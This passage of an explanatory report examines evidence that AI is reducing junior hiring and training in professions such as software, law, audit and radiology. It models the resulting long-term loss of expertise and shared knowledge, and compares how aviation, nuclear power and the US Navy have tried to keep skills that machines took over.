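Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior tasks soon, though their data can't test this directly. If they are right, expectations about AI caused some of the early decline before AI did any of the work, and hiring could recover if employers overestimated AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have become less definite about when AI's effects began. In a follow-up published in February, they acknowledged that meaningful effects may have begun as late as 2024,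 according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

Remote work, interest rates and the end of a hiring boom can explain much of what happened in 2022 and 2023, when few firms used AI. They are a less convincing explanation for why the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026, when AI was much more widely used. AI probably contributed to that later growth, but this is an inference from timing, and no study has isolated the size of its effect.

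### Fewer hires, fewer vacancies, different duties

Studies of vacancies are less reliable than studies of hires. The British research found that advertisements for highly exposed occupations fell by 23.4 percent. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, cites another estimate in which British advertisements for exposed occupations were 5.5 percent below their earlier trend by mid-2025. The two estimates probably differ partly because they use different comparisons. Generative AI also makes advertisements easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that employers then post more of them with less intention to hire.

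Unemployment figures are a poor measure of lost training places. The Economic Policy Institute, in another post in the series, reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak labour market. That may well be correct for the labour market as a whole, but a graduate who wanted to train as an auditor and works in a shop instead doesn't count as unemployed, even though the audit profession has lost a trainee.

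The work given to juniors who do get hired may also have changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match job advertisements to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for juniors at firms that had adopted AI, with no similar change in advertisements for seniors. They found no measurable sign of senior tasks appearing in the junior advertisements, which would be expected if juniors were getting more demanding work instead.

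A change in the tasks junior workers do could matter as much for their learning as a change in the number of jobs, as it could for a junior lawyer who no longer reads 400 leases. Job advertisements are weak evidence of such changes because they describe a job before anyone has started it, and a manager may give a new recruit harder work without having advertised it.

### Software, audit, law and radiology

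Of the professions that supply overseers, software has the best data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list it among the occupations where employment of early-career workers has fallen substantially, and the British study found that advertisements for software engineers and data analysts had some of the steepest falls. Employment trends also differ by job title. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, cites IEEE Spectrum figures showing that employment of American "programmers" fell by 27.5 percent between 2023 and 2025, while that of "software developers" fell by 0.3 percent. These figures cover workers of all ages. Programmers mostly write code to someone else's design, so AI may have replaced more of their work, but some may simply have been given a new title.

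None of the studies described here reports junior hiring in audit, law or radiology separately. Accountants rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, so the effects of the two are particularly hard to tell apart in their case. McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive* lists legal and finance professionals among the British occupations with the biggest falls in job advertisements, but does not separate junior posts from senior ones in that list.

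The payroll study is especially uninformative about lawyers. Their exposure ratings are relatively low, so a fall in junior hiring at law firms could shrink the measured gap. An American law degree takes three years after a first degree, so most junior lawyers are in the 26-to-30 age group, where the gap was about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

Radiologists are even older when they start, because they go to medical school first. Hospitals also tend to have a fixed number of training places, often publicly funded. The number of trainee radiologists could therefore hold steady for years, with nothing unusual in employment data, while software took over the simpler scans they used to learn from.

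### Why a headcount doesn't measure learning

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a similar blind spot in data on AI use and calls it the "stock-formation gap". The "stock" is the ability people already have, and "formation" is the process of acquiring it. One person can use one skill while forming another, as the experienced Python programmers did when they were learning Trio.

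AI companies can analyse millions of conversations, which show what people asked for and what they got. Most of the professional users in these data already know their field. The conversations also don't show whether a user could now do the task alone. Experiments test that, but on about a thousand people at most. Fan defines the quantity to measure as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do without AI at the start and K₁ is what she can do without it after a period of use. The tests should include new problems and check what she remembers after a delay.

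Output can improve while ΔK is zero or negative. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their scores rose in unsupervised tests but fell in supervised ones.

Fan is writing about records of AI use, but the same defect is worse in payroll data, which don't even show what a worker produced. Suppose 100 juniors used to enter a profession each year and 60 of them became good enough to check other people's work. If payroll data show that only 81 now enter, they don't show how many will reach that level. It would still be 60 if 74 percent succeed, but only 32 if AI does the instructive part of the job and 40 percent succeed.

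AI could push the success rate in either direction. In one 211-person trial that Fan reviews, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In other trials, people who had used AI did worse on their own. A profession could therefore hire fewer juniors and still end up with as many competent people as before, or hire the same number and end up with fewer.

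To close the gap, Fan proposes linking records of how people use AI, with their consent, to tests they take without AI. Researchers would also randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, gives hints or comments on the person's own attempt. An audit firm could adapt the trial proposed for law trainees. Its own trainees would look for planted errors in a set of accounts, without AI, in their first week and again a year later.

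## What happens to the supply of experts when fewer juniors are trained?

When a profession hires fewer juniors, any shortage of experts appears years later, because the missing juniors would have spent those years in training. By the time anyone notices the shortage, the profession has already taken on further small cohorts. The example below uses invented numbers to show how long the effects can last.

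### An illustration with 30,000 experts

Suppose a profession takes in 1,000 trainees a year, trains them for 8 years and keeps them for another 30. Each year 1,000 people qualify and 1,000 retire, so it has 30,000 experts. In year 0 it halves its intake. In year 18 it goes back to 1,000 trainees a year because it has lost 5,000 experts.

| Year | Event | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intake falls to 500 | 30,000 |
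| 8 | The first small cohort qualifies | 30,000 |
| 18 | Intake returns to 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 26 | Full cohorts start to qualify again | 21,000 |
| 38 | The first small cohort retires | 21,000 |
| 56 | The last small cohort has retired | 30,000 |

For the first 8 years, everyone who qualifies started training before the cut. After that, 500 people qualify each year while 1,000 retire. The number of experts falls by another 4,000 after the intake is restored in year 18, because eight small cohorts are still in training. It then stays at 21,000 for 12 years, with 1,000 people qualifying and 1,000 retiring each year. It recovers only as the small cohorts retire and full ones replace them.

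During the decline, experts' average experience since qualifying rises from 15 years to nearly 18 by year 26, because the profession is short of younger members. An employer who judged the profession's health by its members' experience would therefore think it was improving.

The example assumes that every trainee qualifies, nobody leaves early, and people are fully expert on the day they qualify. It also assumes that the profession will keep needing 30,000 experts. If AI let each expert do 50% more work, 21,000 experts could do slightly more than 30,000 did before, and there would be no shortage.

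Shorter training reduces the damage because new experts arrive sooner after intake is restored. Suppose training takes 3 years instead of 8, and the profession again restores its intake when it is down to 25,000 experts. It reaches that point in year 13. The number of experts falls to a low of 23,500 in year 16 and recovers fully in year 46. A profession with short training can therefore correct the same mistake sooner and lose fewer experts than one with long training, such as radiology.

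The profession could also try to catch up by taking in 1,500 trainees a year from year 18, which would bring it back to 30,000 experts in year 41 instead of year 56. But in year 26 it would have 12,000 trainees and only 21,000 experts to teach them, compared with 8,000 trainees and 30,000 experts before the cut. The number of trainees per expert would more than double, which would be difficult in a field like surgery, where trainees compete for time at the operating table.

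### Why firms may train too few people

Everyone in a profession might want to avoid such a shortage, but individual firms decide how many juniors to train. Suppose a law firm spends $150,000 worth of senior lawyers' time on training a junior, and the training adds $400,000 to what she can earn over her career. The training is worth its cost, but once she has completed it, a rival firm that spent nothing on it can offer her a salary that reflects her new skills. Her employer has to match the offer or lose her, and either way it doesn't get its $150,000 back.

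Some of the benefit of training a junior goes to later employers or to society instead of the firm that paid for it, which is called a training externality. People outside the profession also benefit. If a junior moves to another firm and catches a serious mistake in an AI system's draft 15 years later, the client gains, but the firm that trained her gets nothing.

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker identified the problem of poaching, in which other firms hire away the workers an employer has trained. Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that employers get around it by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. Law firms, for example, bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. In his example, if a junior brings in $160,000 more than her salary during training, the firm can afford to train her. If an AI system takes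 over the contract review and she brings in only $40,000 more than her salary, the firm loses $110,000 by training her, even though the training is still worth $400,000 to her.

She would gain by paying the $110,000 herself, but few people starting a career have that much money. Borrowing it is also difficult, because a bank can't repossess what she has learned if she fails to repay. Students do borrow large sums for degrees, often with government backing, but lenders may be more reluctant to finance two years of working beside a good lawyer, because that training leads to no certificate and an outsider can't easily check its value.

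Firms also train more than Becker's argument would suggest. German firms, for example, bear part of the cost of apprenticeships that teach widely useful skills. In 1998 Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that they do so because an employer knows better than its rivals which of its workers are good, so it can keep them while paying them less than they are worth. The training externality therefore gives firms a reason to train too few people, but it doesn't mean they will train nobody once juniors cost more than they produce.

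### Learning from a weaker mentor

Ide models this problem across a whole economy, and in the June 2026 version he concludes that automation can damage expertise even if every junior keeps a job. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and a novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she works for.

Each project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them, and the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. Because each expert needs more than one novice, there are too few novices for every expert to run a project, and only the more skilled experts do. Each of them passes their skill on to several novices, while the least skilled experts train none, so average skill rises from one generation to the next.

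Novices accept lower pay to work for a better expert because they will earn more later. But wages cannot fall below zero, and novices have no savings to pay for a place, so more novices want to work for the very best experts than those experts can take on. Ide treats very long hours for modest pay as close to a zero wage. He suggests this is one reason fewer than 1 percent of applicants get internships at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, though he accepts that the banks' efforts to pick the best applicants also play a part.

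In the long run, output in the model grows each period by a factor of

(N − I)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. For the graphs in his paper, Ide uses N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. Each working expert then has 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30 percent per period (1.7^0.5 ≈ 1.30). Now suppose AI takes over another 0.5 of a task from the novices on each project. Each expert needs only 1.2 novices, and growth drops to about 10 percent per period (1.2^0.5 ≈ 1.10).

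No novice loses her job in this example. Before the change, the most skilled 59 percent of experts employed all the novices (1 ÷ 1.7). Afterwards, the most skilled 83 percent do (1 ÷ 1.2). Some novices therefore learn from experts who were previously not skilled enough to employ any, and they later pass on that lower level of skill. A count of experts, like the one in the example of the 30,000, would show no change.

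Automation also raises output at once, because machines in this example are twice as productive as novices and the extra experts can now run projects. Output is 68 percent higher in the first period than it would have been without automation, 41 percent higher in the second and 19 percent higher in the third. In the fourth period it is slightly lower, and the gap then widens. Ide's discount rate suggests that a period is about ten years, so the loss would take about 30 years to appear. He chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

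The best experts automate novices' work because they have little reason not to. A novice would pay a great deal to keep her place with one of them, but she can offer only her labour, which automation has made less valuable. Whether society is worse off depends on how much it values future incomes relative to present ones.

### When automation gives novices better mentors

AI could also lead an expert to teach more novices overall, because if machines need less supervision than novices, she can run more projects at once. In the example, she would have to run about 42 percent more projects to teach as many novices as before (1.7 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.42).

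That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the time an expert spends supervising a project is the sum of the time she spends on each task. Even if the machines needed no supervision, the time she saved would only be enough to supervise as many novices on other projects as the machines had replaced. If the machines needed any supervision, she would end up with fewer novices. She would end up with more only if the time saved on automated tasks also made the remaining tasks quicker to supervise. Ide thinks the fall in junior employment at firms using AI fits displacement better than this scale effect, at least so far. Overseers of AI agents may save particularly little time, since they have to review long runs of work.

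New junior tasks would help more directly. If a technology gave each expert in the example another half a novice's worth of work to hand out, growth would rise to about 48 percent per period (2.2^0.5 ≈ 1.48). Ide mentions the electronic spreadsheet, which eliminated clerical arithmetic but gave junior analysts complex formulas to check. Checking AI output could become a junior task of this kind, as long as a senior goes through the results with the junior. Ide also finds that automating tasks that novices learn nothing from does not harm the next generation's skills.

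Researchers have tested parts of this argument in other settings. Ide cites Paul Oyer, who found that economists who finished their doctorates when universities were hiring few people started at lower-ranked institutions and published less in later years. Jaime Arellano-Bover found that people who entered work in bad economic times had lower skills as adults, despite more formal education. He also found that young Spaniards whose first employer was a large firm earned more for years afterwards.

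These studies are good evidence that a first job has lasting effects, but weaker evidence that the mentor is the reason, because a high-ranked department or a large firm also offers time, money and a reputation. Nobody has yet shown that juniors are ending up with weaker mentors because of AI. Ide cites press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but treats these as anecdotes. To test the idea, researchers would have to follow individual juniors and record whom they worked for, which payroll totals cannot show.

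The assumption in Ide's model that a novice becomes exactly as good as her mentor is clearly false, and it affects the result. Many juniors learn from several seniors, and some surpass all of them. An expert with fewer novices can also give each one more attention. In an extension of the model, Ide finds that this extra attention could offset part of the loss.

### When an apprenticeship still pays

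Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a single master and apprentice instead of a whole economy. The apprentice cannot pay for training or credibly promise to pay later, so the master gets cheap labour in return and spreads out the teaching to get more of it. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an account from Rayo's business school, describes two effects of AI on this arrangement. AI does the simplest work almost for free, so an apprentice has to know more before she is useful. It also makes fully trained people more productive, so the apprentice has more to learn and the master has more to gain from her later work.

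Which effect is larger depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio. In the 2025 version of their paper, this is the output of a fully trained person using AI divided by the output of AI alone. In a later version, they divide instead by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

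Suppose a trained lawyer using AI produces work worth $300,000 a year, and AI alone produces work worth $100,000. The ratio is 3, which is high enough to guarantee that the apprenticeship survives. A few years later, with better AI, the lawyer produces $500,000 and AI alone produces $200,000. Her lead over the AI has grown from $200,000 to $300,000, but the ratio has fallen to 2.5, which is too low to guarantee this. An employer's experts could therefore become more valuable while its reason for training new ones weakens.

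The constant e comes from how the master spreads out the teaching. In a simplified version of the bargain, the apprentice works unpaid and can leave at any time to earn whatever her current skills are worth. The master teaches her just fast enough that she has no reason to leave. If she discounts future income at a rate r, her output has to grow at the same rate until it reaches the fully trained level, Y. In an apprenticeship of T years, her output therefore starts at Y × e^(−rT), and the present value of her total output to the master is T × Y × e^(−rT).

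That sum is largest when T = 1/r, so she starts at Y/e, about 37 percent of the trained level. If AI alone produces less than that, it can't replace any of her work and the bargain doesn't change. If AI produces more, the early part of the apprenticeship disappears. At a discount rate of 20 percent, training would last 5 years if trained output were more than e (about 2.7) times what AI produces alone, but only about 3.5 years if it were twice as much.

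A shorter apprenticeship is less profitable for the master, but it isn't necessarily worse for the apprentice. In Kellogg Insight's example, junior lawyers skip the menial work, begin with more advanced tasks and finish their training sooner. If the work they skipped taught them little, they may become just as good at checking contracts. But the firm may earn too little from them to hire them at all.

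A company could estimate the ratio by tracking what its trained staff produce with AI and what AI produces without them. Kellogg Insight gives no measured ratio for any profession, so nobody can yet tell from this model whether law or auditing is on the safe side of e. The assumption that apprentices cannot pay for their training later could also change. Firms could ask trainees to accept lower pay for a time after training, and governments could offer grants or loans, though someone would have to bear the cost.

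Rayo would prefer universities to teach students enough general principles that graduates are worth more than AI alone on their first day at work. This would shift the cost of early training from employers to students and universities. The approach would work less well for tacit knowledge.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

An expert also relies on knowledge that a whole profession has built up, such as which treatments work or why a common piece of software fails. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could erode this shared knowledge. Suppose a programmer spends a day finding out why her program crashes. She does it to fix her own program, but what she learns would also help other programmers if she wrote it up. If an AI agent gives her the fix, she has no reason to investigate, and other programmers learn nothing from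 her. Meanwhile, existing knowledge goes out of date as new software and new diseases appear.

A decline in expertise can reinforce itself because people need general knowledge to make sense of a particular case. A doctor who doesn't understand a disease gets little from examining the patient closely, so she puts less effort into it, and the profession then learns even less.

Shared knowledge can collapse in this self-reinforcing way only if the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 percent. If the reward for working out a problem yourself falls by 10 percent, people reduce their effort by 10 percent when the elasticity is 1, and by 41 percent when it is 5 (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

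When shared knowledge is already scarce, halving it reduces the effort needed to prevent further decline to about a quarter. The threshold elasticity is 4 because, at that value, the effort people actually make also falls to a quarter. At an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps disappearing. At 2, their effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers.

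If the elasticity is above the threshold, a profession that starts with plenty of shared knowledge can still sustain it, unless AI becomes so accurate that the knowledge collapses from any starting point. If the elasticity is below the threshold, this collapse does not happen, but more accurate AI still leaves the profession with less shared knowledge in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in both cases AI can help people up to a certain accuracy, beyond which the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice.

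### How likely is a collapse?

Nobody knows the elasticity. In a July 2026 reply, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate it and that popular summaries left out the condition. Studies of how working hours respond to pay usually find elasticities far below 4. But people may cut back on hard thinking much more readily than on working hours, particularly when they can get a good answer in seconds.

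Kallel and El Louadi call for researchers to measure the elasticity, which they define as how strongly effort responds to the accuracy of AI. However, the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its reward. To show which side of the threshold people are on, an experiment would have to measure both how much less they think as AI improves and how much the improvement reduces the reward for thinking.

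How much people cut back on learning as AI improves probably differs between professions. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that high professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, limit this drop in effort because doctors have to learn a certain amount whatever AI can do. Programmers have no such minimum, so their shared knowledge may be more at risk.

The best evidence comes from programming. On Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. This supports the idea that people share less when AI solves their immediate problem. But Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages. Programmers may also use the time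 they save to work on harder problems and publish what they find. If they did so systematically, the mechanism behind the collapse would fail.

The main version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object to this assumption, which is hard to reconcile with AI's role in designing new proteins, an example Acemoglu and colleagues mention. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge without human help. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but the other conclusions hold as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human learning. The more research AI can do alone, the less reason this model gives to worry about the total amount of knowledge. Oversight would still require people who understand that knowledge well enough to check how an AI system applies it.

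Robbins raises a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Each generation in the model consists of identical people who disappear before the next one arrives, so no older experts are left to teach or keep contributing. She argues that including older experts would change the paper's main results about when knowledge is stable. Real professions have overlapping generations, like the 30 cohorts in the example of the 30,000 experts. People who trained before AI could keep adding to shared knowledge for decades, which would at least slow a collapse. But if their successors make less effort, the overlap may only postpone it.

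Acemoglu and colleagues also work out what a government should do if its only tool is to make AI less accurate. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the government would first impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to let people rebuild shared knowledge, and then permanently cap AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. Deliberately making AI's advice worse would also harm the patients and clients who depend on it today.

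They would rather improve the way people pool what they have learned and checked. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, this always makes people better off and makes a collapse less likely. For example, hospitals could publish the AI errors their radiologists catch, so radiologists elsewhere can learn from scans they never saw.

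## How have aviation, nuclear power and the military kept skills that machines took over?

Sharing AI errors helps only people who know enough to learn from them. Aviation, nuclear power and the armed forces have decades of experience maintaining skills that people need but seldom use. Their main method is recurrent training, in which people practice and are tested at fixed intervals to keep their qualifications valid. Nobody has shown by experiment that this prevents accidents, but these fields have learned a lot about which skills fade and how practice gets cut.

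### Which skills airline pilots lose

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, a flight management computer keeps track of the route, and an alerting system announces equipment faults. Pilots still learn to do all of this themselves, but they rarely have to. A 1971 experiment tested pilots who had not flown for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults.

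In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 airline pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different systems.

The pilots' manual flying skills had lasted well. During the arrival and approach, turning off the automation made no statistically significant difference to how well they held their course, speed and altitude, although only 2 of the 16 ever practised with all of it off. Casner told Inside Science that such skills are like "tying shoes or riding a bike". With so few pilots, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline.

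The pilots did much worse when navigating without the computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all the pilots could still work the older navigation equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what came next.

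Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
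| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Noticing a fault was clearly not enough. All five pilots who didn't look at another altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did 7 of the 11 who did look. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.)

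Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those failures rather than how to diagnose new ones.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). The researchers think pilots lose their skills when they daydream instead of following what the automation is doing. But the correlations would look the same if weaker pilots found it harder to concentrate. The researchers also had no record of how well these pilots navigated 20 years earlier, so they inferred the loss from one day's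 performance.

Manual skills also need some practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing, and found that their level of practice and training mattered. Casner's results on navigation and diagnosis are more relevant to overseers, whose work is mostly mental.

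### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and its speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. The autopilot switched off, and the two co-pilots at the controls had to fly by hand at high altitude. They raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. It fell 38,000 feet into the Atlantic, as Reuters' *Rio-Paris crash probe finds pilots ignored warnings* (2011) describes, and all 228 people on board died.

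The French accident investigator, the BEA (2012), found that the crew never diagnosed the stall. It attributed this partly to an absence of training in flying by hand at high altitude and in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012), the final report described the co-pilots as "completely surprised".

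The investigators' finding about this crash fits never-skilling better than deskilling, because the crew had not learned to fly the airliner by hand at cruising altitude, where it handles differently than when coming in to land. People nevertheless often cite the crash as a case of deskilling, and Reuters mentions critics who said that computerised flight had eroded manual skill.

Poor training was only part of the explanation. The BEA noted that the cockpit had no clear display of the speed inconsistencies the computers had identified. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that Airbus and Air France already knew the sensors could ice up and had started modifying them, though not yet on this aircraft. The European regulator also knew but had not made the change compulsory.

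### What the US regulator asks of airlines

Under the traditional US rules, an airline captain trains or is tested about every six months, and other pilots about once a year. Airlines can instead follow the *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The program replaces fixed hours of training with tests of proficiency based on a detailed analysis of the job.

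Airlines must train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand. These now include recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, both of which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do. The FAA's non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), warns that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, which may leave them unready for an emergency. It recommends that airlines let them fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and sometimes the entire flight, when the weather and workload allow. It also recommends that airlines give every pilot regular turns at the controls on long flights with spare pilots.

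The FAA also concedes that many of the exercises required in recurrent training are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's true skill. It therefore recommends adding situations that pilots don't expect. This agrees with what Casner and colleagues found about practising familiar failures.

Nobody knows how well the guidance works. The FAA advises airlines not to set a quota of manual flying hours unless scientific evidence supports one, so captains decide for themselves when to switch off the automation. The FAA had already issued two safety alerts on manual flying, in 2013 and 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. Repeating Casner's experiment with today's pilots would show whether their navigation and diagnosis have improved.

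### A licence that lapses without practice

A nuclear power reactor can run at steady output for months, so its operators seldom start it up or shut it down, and they may never face a serious emergency. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found serious deficiencies in the operators' training, and the simulator they had trained on was not programmed to reproduce the conditions they met that day. Like the Air France co-pilots, they couldn't handle the emergency because nobody had taught them how, not because they had forgotten.

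In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and their operators, to write rules on simulator training and repeated examinations. Those rules took effect in May 1987, as the Federal Register (1994) records. They are unusually specific about how operators keep a licence, and eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, the government's online text, sets them out:

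- The licence covers one plant. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves that employer.
- The operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short can return only after 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant.
- Every operator goes through a requalification programme lasting at most 24 months, and a new one follows promptly. It includes a written examination, and there is an operating test every year.

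The rules also list 27 operations and faults that operators must handle or help handle, where they apply to the plant. Operators must do 12 of these every year, including start-ups, loss of electrical power and loss of coolant. They must do the other 15, such as failure of an automatic control system, every two years. They can use a simulator for those they cannot do at the real plant. A plant can replace the list with a programme based on its own systematic analysis of the job if the NRC approves the programme.

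The company that runs the plant provides the requalification programme and keeps each operator's examination answers until the licence is renewed. NRC inspectors aim to observe some of the training every quarter. Simulators are also tested, and NRC rules require the company to correct any differences from the real plant.

A newer set of rules, which plants can choose to follow, is stricter about failed examinations. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, an operator who fails the requalification examination must stop work until she has had more training and passed a second attempt. The NRC adopted these rules in March 2026, according to Campbell (*Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The intervals above may also change, because the NRC is revising the older rules (*The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026).

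No American power reactor has had a partial meltdown since Three Mile Island. Requalification probably helped, but the industry also changed its equipment, its emergency procedures and how plants share lessons from faults, so nobody can separate the effects.

### When the Navy replaced teachers with discs

The US Navy used computers to teach officers a skill that people still had to perform themselves. Until 2003, new surface warfare officers, who run and steer the Navy's ships, spent several months at a school in Newport, Rhode Island, before going to sea. In 2003, the Navy replaced this course with a set of computer discs and sent new officers straight to their ships. They were supposed to study the discs between duties and learn the rest from more experienced officers. The Navy expected to save money and get officers to sea sooner.

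Officers could learn the rules for avoiding collisions from the discs, but the discs provided no way to check whether they could apply those rules at night in heavy traffic. Ships' officers also had to do the teaching on top of their other work. In 2010 a Navy review panel criticised the cuts to training, crews and maintenance, and by 2012 the Navy had brought back about two months of classroom teaching.

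Two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing seven sailors on the USS Fitzgerald in June and ten on the USS John S. McCain in August. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Fitzgerald collision on the bridge team's failure to get out of the other ship's way in time, and listed the Navy's poor oversight of training, scheduling and fatigue among the contributing factors. On the McCain, the crew had accidentally moved control of the steering from one touchscreen station to another and thought the steering had failed. The Board found that the probable cause of that collision was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge.

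The investigators did not name the discs in either finding of cause. The youngest officers in 2017 had joined after classroom teaching returned, but officers who learned from the discs would by then have been in the middle ranks, where they were supposed to teach the juniors. The discs could therefore have weakened training on board long after the Navy withdrew them. This inference is plausible, but the investigators did not establish it.

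In early 2018, the Navy tested 164 junior officers who had recently qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. Examiners had no concerns about 27 of them, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. The officers generally knew the collision rules, but many struggled to apply them. There is no similar test from before 2003, so nobody can say how much worse they were than their predecessors.

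The Navy has since added simulator courses, a logbook in which officers record their time steering ships, and assessments throughout officers' careers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2019 that the Navy still lacked standard criteria for judging officers' ship handling at sea and had no plan for analysing the logbooks. The Navy therefore could not tell whether the new training worked. Collisions are too rare to be a useful measure.

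### Could the world forget how to design a nuclear weapon?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that a skill can disappear even when the documents survive. Their article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, draws on interviews with American weapons designers and on the history of earlier bomb programmes. They wrote that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". A country that wanted them again would have to rediscover much of what its designers once knew.

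Part of their evidence is that copying a bomb was slow. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, yet each needed years of its own work. The time needed to make plutonium could also explain the delay. The designers' own accounts are more direct support. Their computer programs only approximated an explosion, so the designers had to judge how far to trust a result when a new design differed from those already tested. They developed that judgment by making predictions and then checking them against tests.

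The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so weapon designers could no longer learn from testing their own designs. The weapons laboratories recorded interviews with retiring designers, set up courses for new ones, and spent heavily on supercomputers and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. New designers could also check their calculations against data from old tests. In 2015, Congress created a programme to exercise the skills needed to design and produce a weapon, whether or not the country needed a new one.

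This response has kept people working on the problems, but it can't fully show that they are as good as their predecessors. A designer can compare her simulation with a test from 1980, but she already knows the result.

One manufacturing skill did disappear. In the 2000s, the US government needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the process cost about $69 million. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original material had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which the modern process removed. The people who first made Fogbank had not known the impurity mattered, so interviewing them before they retired would not have saved this knowledge.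 Regular production might have exposed the problem while they were still there to help.

### Why the nuclear operators' system holds together

The system for reactor operators relies less on goodwill than the others. It specifies what operators must practise, provides a realistic place to practise, and requires the plant's owner to pay. The NRC can refuse to renew an operator's licence, and a plant cannot run without enough licensed operators.

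An expiry date on a certificate protects a skill only if somebody is willing to stop the work when it passes. In 2017 the Navy had some of the elements described above, but not the power to stop work. Its crews were supposed to hold current certificates in skills such as seamanship, but the Government Accountability Office found that 37 percent of the warfare certificates for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June of that year. The ships kept sailing because the organisation that set the standard also needed them at sea.

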